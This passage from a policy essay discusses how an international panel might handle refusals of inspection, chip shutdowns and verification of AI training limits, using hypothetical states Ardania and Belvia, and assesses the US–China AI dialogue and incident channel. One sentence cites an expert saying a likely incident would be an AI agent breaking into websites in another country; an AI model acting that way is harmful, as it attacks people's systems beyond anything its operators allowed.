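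The panel would also need a rule for refusals. Shavit compares them to refusals during a financial audit, which suggest guilt. Baker and colleagues say judges could presume a violation, as in nuclear safeguards, or treat the refusal as a separate, procedural offence. The procedural rule is safer because the panel could punish Belvia for refusing without claiming to know what was in the building, and it would have led to the right finding about Iraq.

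### While the question is open

Baker and colleagues propose increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would ask for clarification, then focus their checks on the suspect site or company. If doubts remained, they could ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows, and in an extreme case demand that the chips be switched off during the investigation. The other states could also impose a partial penalty, to stop a government from building up a large violation from many small, doubtful ones.

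The MIRI draft goes furthest. If its technical body decides that inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a declared site, the owner must switch off the hardware and let inspectors confirm that it stays off. This puts the burden of proof on the accused, which suits a treaty based on the view that a single violation could be catastrophic. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, switching off 32,000 chips for a month would cost an innocent owner about $46 million.

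At 57 percent, Ardania would have good grounds for a search but not for a penalty, since there is still a 43 percent chance that Belvia is innocent. Ardania could agree in advance to pay for the lost computing time if inspectors found nothing, much as the CTBT's council could charge a state for a frivolous inspection request. A shutdown also has to come early, because once training has finished, a state can copy the weights to ordinary storage and hide them, and shutting down the building would not undo the violation.

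### How this differs from seismic monitoring

A training run sends no signal abroad like the seismic waves from an underground explosion. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) groups the test-ban network with satellites and radar as ways of finding violations outside declared sites, and notes that governments have accepted such remote methods very widely. With AI, these methods can at best show a building, its cooling equipment and its heat. But chips, unlike small explosions, can be counted in advance and can keep signed records. They come from a few factories, carry serial numbers and can store logs for years, so inspectors could still examine a run long after xenon from a nuclear test would have decayed. These advantages exist only if states set up a chip register and the logs before the dispute, whereas the seismic network can detect a test by a state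 that never agreed to anything.

### Could the US–China dialogue carry such a complaint?

The United States and China have no agreed limit on training runs, so neither could yet accuse the other of breaking one. Their talks about AI started badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". But later that year the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

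In September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements in which the two governments also promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

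The channel seems to be meant for accidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) said the channel was still under development and would cover incidents involving each country's own models. Neither government appears to have published results from a meeting.

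Ardania could ask its private question through such a channel. Triolo expects the channel to need technical staff, and a specialist who could answer within days would be more useful than an ambassador who has to wait three weeks for instructions. The announcements would not oblige the other side to answer, admit inspectors or accept a ruling. Using the channel for accusations could also weaken it, because a government will send fewer warnings if it expects them to be used as evidence against it. A complaint about a Chinese training run would almost certainly raise the question of where the chips came from, and so bring up the export controls that dominated the talks in 2024.
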